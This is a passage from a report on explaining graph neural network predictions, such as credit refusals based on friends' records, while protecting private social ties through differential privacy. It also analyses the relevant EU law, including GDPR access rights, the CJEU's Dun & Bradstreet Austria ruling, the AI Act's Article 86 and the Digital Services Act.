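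A platform that releases exact explanation scores should avoid gradient-based explanations. If it adds noise to the scores, no ranking of explanation methods is dependable, so it would have to attack its own explanations to find out which methods expose more private links.

### Choosing from a list fixed in advance

Adding noise to a counterfactual is difficult because nobody can say in advance how much one tie might change the result of the search. Yao and Zhao's method, PRIVCFS, avoids the search. It lists possible answers using only public information, scores each one on the real network, and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen.

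The list comes from a public snapshot of the network, such as an old version. It covers up to 12 of the person's ties in the snapshot and 12 of their attributes. Each candidate deletes at most two ties and blanks at most three attributes, which allows up to 23,621 combinations. A candidate $S$ with $s$ changes has the utility

$$u(S)=\begin{cases}0.7+0.2\left(1-\dfrac{s}{5}\right)+0.1\,r & \text{if } S \text{ changes the prediction}\\[1.5ex] 0.2 & \text{if } S \text{ is empty}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

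where $r$ is the share of the deleted ties that really exist, or 1 if the candidate deletes none. Deleting a tie that doesn't exist has no effect. The method then uses the exponential mechanism, which picks $S$ with probability

$$P(S)=\frac{e^{\varepsilon u(S)/2}}{\sum_{S'}e^{\varepsilon u(S')/2}}$$

At $\varepsilon=8$, a candidate with a utility of 0.9 is $e^{8\times0.7/2}\approx16$ times as likely to be selected as one with a utility of 0.2. At $\varepsilon=1$, it is only about 1.4 times as likely.

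The guarantee holds because utilities lie between 0 and 1. Adding or removing one tie changes the numerator and denominator each by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so no probability changes by more than a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. This bound applies to the complete answer, however the model behaves.

Suppose the snapshot lists Ana's ties to Ben and Cara, only Ben has missed a payment, and the lender flags anyone with a friend who has. Ignoring attributes, there are four candidates. The table compares the real network with one in which Ana and Ben are no longer friends, so the model doesn't flag her.

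| Answer | $\varepsilon=8$, friends | $\varepsilon=8$, not friends | $\varepsilon=1$, friends | $\varepsilon=1$, not friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the tie to Ben | 52% | 19% | 30% | 24% |
| Delete both ties | 44% | 19% | 30% | 24% |
| Delete the tie to Cara | 1% | 19% | 19% | 24% |
| No change | 2% | 43% | 21% | 27% |

At $\varepsilon=8$, the answer Ana gets would clear her 96% of the time, but it also reveals a good deal about whether she and Ben are still friends. At $\varepsilon=1$, it reveals little about that but would clear her only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random.

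Yao and Zhao audited the method at $\varepsilon=8$ with 80 pairs of networks from each of Cora and CiteSeer. The networks in each pair differed by one tie near the node to be explained. An ideal attacker, who knew both networks and the exact probability of every answer, had to tell from one answer which network was real. The AUC was 0.50 on average and 0.59 for the worst pair. The probability of any answer differed between paired networks by at most a factor of 35, far below the permitted 2,981.

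These results are encouraging, but all except the limit of 2,981 depend on the networks and on the length of the lists. For over 90% of the pairs, the tie made no difference to the answer. In Ana's case, with four candidates, the same attacker would have an AUC of about 0.80.

The explanations were often wrong. Yao and Zhao describe noise as the part of the method that lowered the success rate least, because the random choice kept 83–97% of the success rate that always choosing the best candidate on each list would have achieved. But the lists seldom contained a working answer. With a snapshot of 50% or 70% of the ties, only 14–22% of the answers for ordinary nodes changed the prediction, compared with 96–100% for a counterfactual explainer without privacy. For borderline nodes the figure was 35–61%. The short public list exists only to protect privacy, so the failures it causes also result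 from protecting privacy.

Nearly all the failures were wrong answers rather than empty ones. The platform can't filter out the wrong answers because the filtering would depend on the private ties, so a refused applicant could follow the advice and still be refused. The answers were also longer than necessary, with three or four changes on average. At most two of these could be ties, even though blanking attributes alone never changed a prediction in the borderline tests.

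Adding noise to the network first did even worse. With the same lists and Gaussian noise at a budget of 7.2, none of the answers for borderline nodes worked.

The need for a public snapshot is a serious drawback for a social network. The success rates of 14–22% and 35–61% depended on a snapshot that revealed at least half of the real ties, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything in it. An explanation can also delete only ties in the snapshot, so if Ana was refused because of a friendship that began last month, the method can't identify it. The method treats attributes as public too, so it would protect her tie to Ben but not his payment record. The prediction itself, and a model trained on private ties, can also leak private information independently of the explanation.

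Each explanation uses up more of the privacy budget. Ten explanations at $\varepsilon=8$ use a total of 80, and explanations given to different people count toward the same total if they depend on the same tie. Keeping the total at 8 would leave 0.8 for each of the ten, and even at $\varepsilon=1$ only 9–13% of the explanations for ordinary nodes worked. A platform that explains every friend suggestion would quickly exhaust any meaningful budget.

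### Explanations for groups

Protecting private links reduces accuracy much less when an explanation covers many people at once. Suppose the lender publishes the number of flagged applicants it would clear if it ignored their friends' payments, which is 6,000. One tie affects at most two people's flags, so it changes the count by at most 2. Laplace noise, another standard kind, then needs a scale of $2/\varepsilon$. At a strict privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 28, which hardly matters for a count of 6,000 but would make a count of 40 useless.

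Protecting a whole person requires more noise. Someone with 500 friends could change the count by up to 501, so the noise would have a standard deviation of about 7,100. The lender would have to limit how many of each person's friends it counts.

Research on group-level explanations has mostly not addressed privacy. Yao and Zhao point out that GCFExplainer, which looks for counterfactuals at the level of whole graphs, assumes full access to the private data, as other counterfactual explainers do. Summarising explanations across a group isn't enough to protect privacy without noise or a minimum group size. For example, one of the military study's rules for reversing predictions covered only four people.

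A group explanation shows Ana how the lender's model works, but not which friend led to her refusal. That may be enough for an auditor. But if Ana knows the rule, her flag alone is evidence that Ben has missed a payment, and no protection applied to the explanation can prevent that.

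## What does European law require when an explanation contains other people's data?

No method can accurately explain why Ana was refused and also hide everything about Ben. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Ana a right to an explanation and Ben a right to the protection of his data. When these rights conflict, a regulator or a court decides how much of Ben's data Ana may see.

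Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

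### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna Administrative Court, the information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment.

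An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling. CK then went to the Vienna court, which appointed an expert who wanted the agency to disclose the data it had processed about CK, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. That list would contain other people's data, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU how to proceed.

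### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach her result. The explanation must therefore be true to the model, not merely convincing. If the agency's actual result differed from the one it gave CK, the agency must explain how it reached the actual result.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet that standard, and a company must meet it even if its model is complicated. Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, concludes that companies should not disclose the algorithm at all. That goes further than the CJEU, which rejected only the "mere communication" of a formula. But the blog does cite a reason for caution, which is research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which people who received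 more information about how an algorithm worked showed worse judgement on average.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far changing the data would have altered her result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It left the Vienna court to decide whether this was enough in her case and did not specify which changes a company has to consider. If Ben and Cara have both missed a payment, a lender that varies one record at a time could truthfully tell Ana that neither missed payment made any difference.

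### Who decides about other people's data

Neither the right to an explanation nor the right to data protection is absolute. The CJEU held that a company can't withhold all the information just because part of it concerns somebody else. Where possible, the company should communicate the information in a way that doesn't infringe other people's rights.

If the company believes the information it owes the applicant contains protected data about third parties, or trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority (the national data protection regulator) or to a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this rule because a member state can't fix the outcome of the balancing in advance. A national law that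 always prohibited naming an applicant's friends in an explanation would probably fail for the same reason.

This procedure has an advantage over adding noise because the authority can check the explanation against the exact data without showing Ben's record to Ana. The authority can obtain that data, and its staff have a duty of secrecy. The private counterfactuals that Yao and Zhao tested often failed to change the prediction, and such wrong explanations are hard to reconcile with a right to know what the company "actually applied".

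### When the score depends on friends

The third parties in CK's case were people whom the agency had scored by the same process, not contacts in a social network. CK wanted their scores only to check her own, so pseudonyms might have protected them. But Ben's data are an input to Ana's score, and she could recognise him from very little information. Applying the judgment to Ana's refusal would therefore extend it to a question that the CJEU did not decide.

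Researchers have already built credit models that use networks. In *Designing Graph Neural Networks in Compliance with the European Artificial Intelligence Act*, Hoffmann, Vatter and Mayer (2024) trained a graph neural network to classify 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks, then ran GNNExplainer on it. The explanation for a customer consisted of influential attributes and a subgraph around that customer. A bank that released the subgraph would also release data about other customers.

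The CJEU said that the applicant should be able to understand which of "his or her personal data" the company used. Read narrowly, this covers only the applicant's own data, so the lender could tell Ana that no change to her income or payment history would have altered the result. That would be true but would hardly help her. However, the CJEU also accepted that the "logic" can involve "personal data and other data", and it stressed that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. A wider reading that includes other people's data fits that purpose better, because the decisive reason for Ana's refusal is a friend's record.

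The tie between Ana and Ben is arguably personal data about both of them, since the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person and a friendship relates to both friends. If so, Ana can ask which ties the lender has recorded for her and have a false one corrected. She usually learns little from this, because she knows who her friends are. Disclosing the tie between Cara and Dev to her is harder to justify, because it isn't about Ana, although a two-layer model can use it to score her.

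Suppose again that only Ben has missed a payment, and that one in ten users overall misses one. The lender could explain the refusal in several ways.

| What the lender tells Ana | What she can contest | What she learns about Ben and Cara |
|---|---|---|
| "We refuse people if a friend has missed a payment." | The use of friends' records | One of the friends the lender counted has missed a payment |
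| The same, with Ben and Cara listed as the friends it counted | Also whether the ties are real | Each has a 53% chance of having missed a payment |
| "Without your tie to Ben, we would have accepted you." | Also the claim about Ben | Ben has missed a payment and Cara hasn't |

The second explanation is probably the best compromise in most cases. It gives the rule and the ties, which are arguably Ana's own data, without naming the friend who made the difference. But if the lender's record of Ben's payments is wrong, Ana could lose a loan because of an error that she can't see and that only Ben has a clear right to correct.

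How much the same wording reveals also depends on how many friends the lender counted. If Ben were the only one, the second explanation would show for certain that he had missed a payment. If there were ten, the chance that any particular friend had missed a payment would rise only from 10% to 15%. This supports the CJEU's insistence on individual balancing, because wording that is safe for one applicant's friends can harm another's.

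### Can a regulator review explanations at scale?

Not every prediction would add to the workload. The duty to explain arises when someone asks, and Article 15(1)(h) requires an explanation only for decisions with significant effects, which would exclude most friend suggestions.

Even so, it could overwhelm an authority. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, 2% of them ask why, and every answer involves a friend's data and takes two hours to review, that one lender would create 4,000 hours of work a year, more than two full-time officials could do. Each review could also be technically difficult. To check the claim about Ben, an official would have to choose how to remove him from the calculation, and that choice can change the answer. Data Protection Report doubts whether authorities and courts have the expertise to assess such material. It also notes that the judgment leaves unclear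 which authority is competent for a global business and how a company would appeal against an order to disclose.

An authority that reviews cases one at a time could also overlook how separate disclosures together reveal Cara's list of friends. The CJEU did not require the authority to ask Cara for her view.

The procedure may also encourage vague explanations. A lender must involve the authority only if it believes the information it owes contains protected data. If it decides that a general statement about "payment behaviour in your network" is enough, it has nothing to submit, and no one examines the case unless Ana complains.

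Individual review can therefore work as an appeal, but not as a check that every automated explanation must pass. It would be more practical for the authority to examine the lender's standard explanations in advance, including the smallest number of friends for which each is acceptable, and then handle disputes individually. The judgment doesn't provide for this arrangement, but the two seem compatible as long as applicants can still get a decision on their own case.

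### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that companies could refuse an access request, or charge for it, because it didn't relate exclusively to data protection. That could affect Ana, who may want an explanation mainly because she wants the loan. EDRi also warns that the proposed changes to Article 22 could make automated decisions the default in areas such as credit.

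These changes are not law. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data. The argument that a tie belongs to both friends depends on that definition.

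### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. In the current text published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right applies when an organisation makes a decision using the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III covers credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

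Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help Ana if a loan officer refused her after reading a model's score. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It has no procedure for handling other people's data, and the GDPR still applies to whatever the explanation discloses, so the conflict over Ben's record remains.

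It is unclear how useful Article 86 of the AI Act is at present. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment doesn't change its date, so on its face it already applies.

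A lender could nevertheless raise two objections. First, the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among the postponed rules. Second, the amended Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. That exemption refers to the whole Act, which seems to include Article 86. Until a court settles these points, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated has a much firmer basis in the GDPR.

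### Friend suggestions and the Digital Services Act

For an ordinary friend suggestion, the more relevant law is Article 27 of the Digital Services Act of 2022. It covers online platforms that use recommender systems, but generally exempts micro and small enterprises. In their terms and conditions, platforms must set out the main parameters of these systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to change those parameters.

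The article requires a general description of the system, not an explanation of each suggestion. If its model gives great weight to mutual friends, a platform could comply by saying so and explaining why. It would not have to tell Ana that Cara knows Dev.
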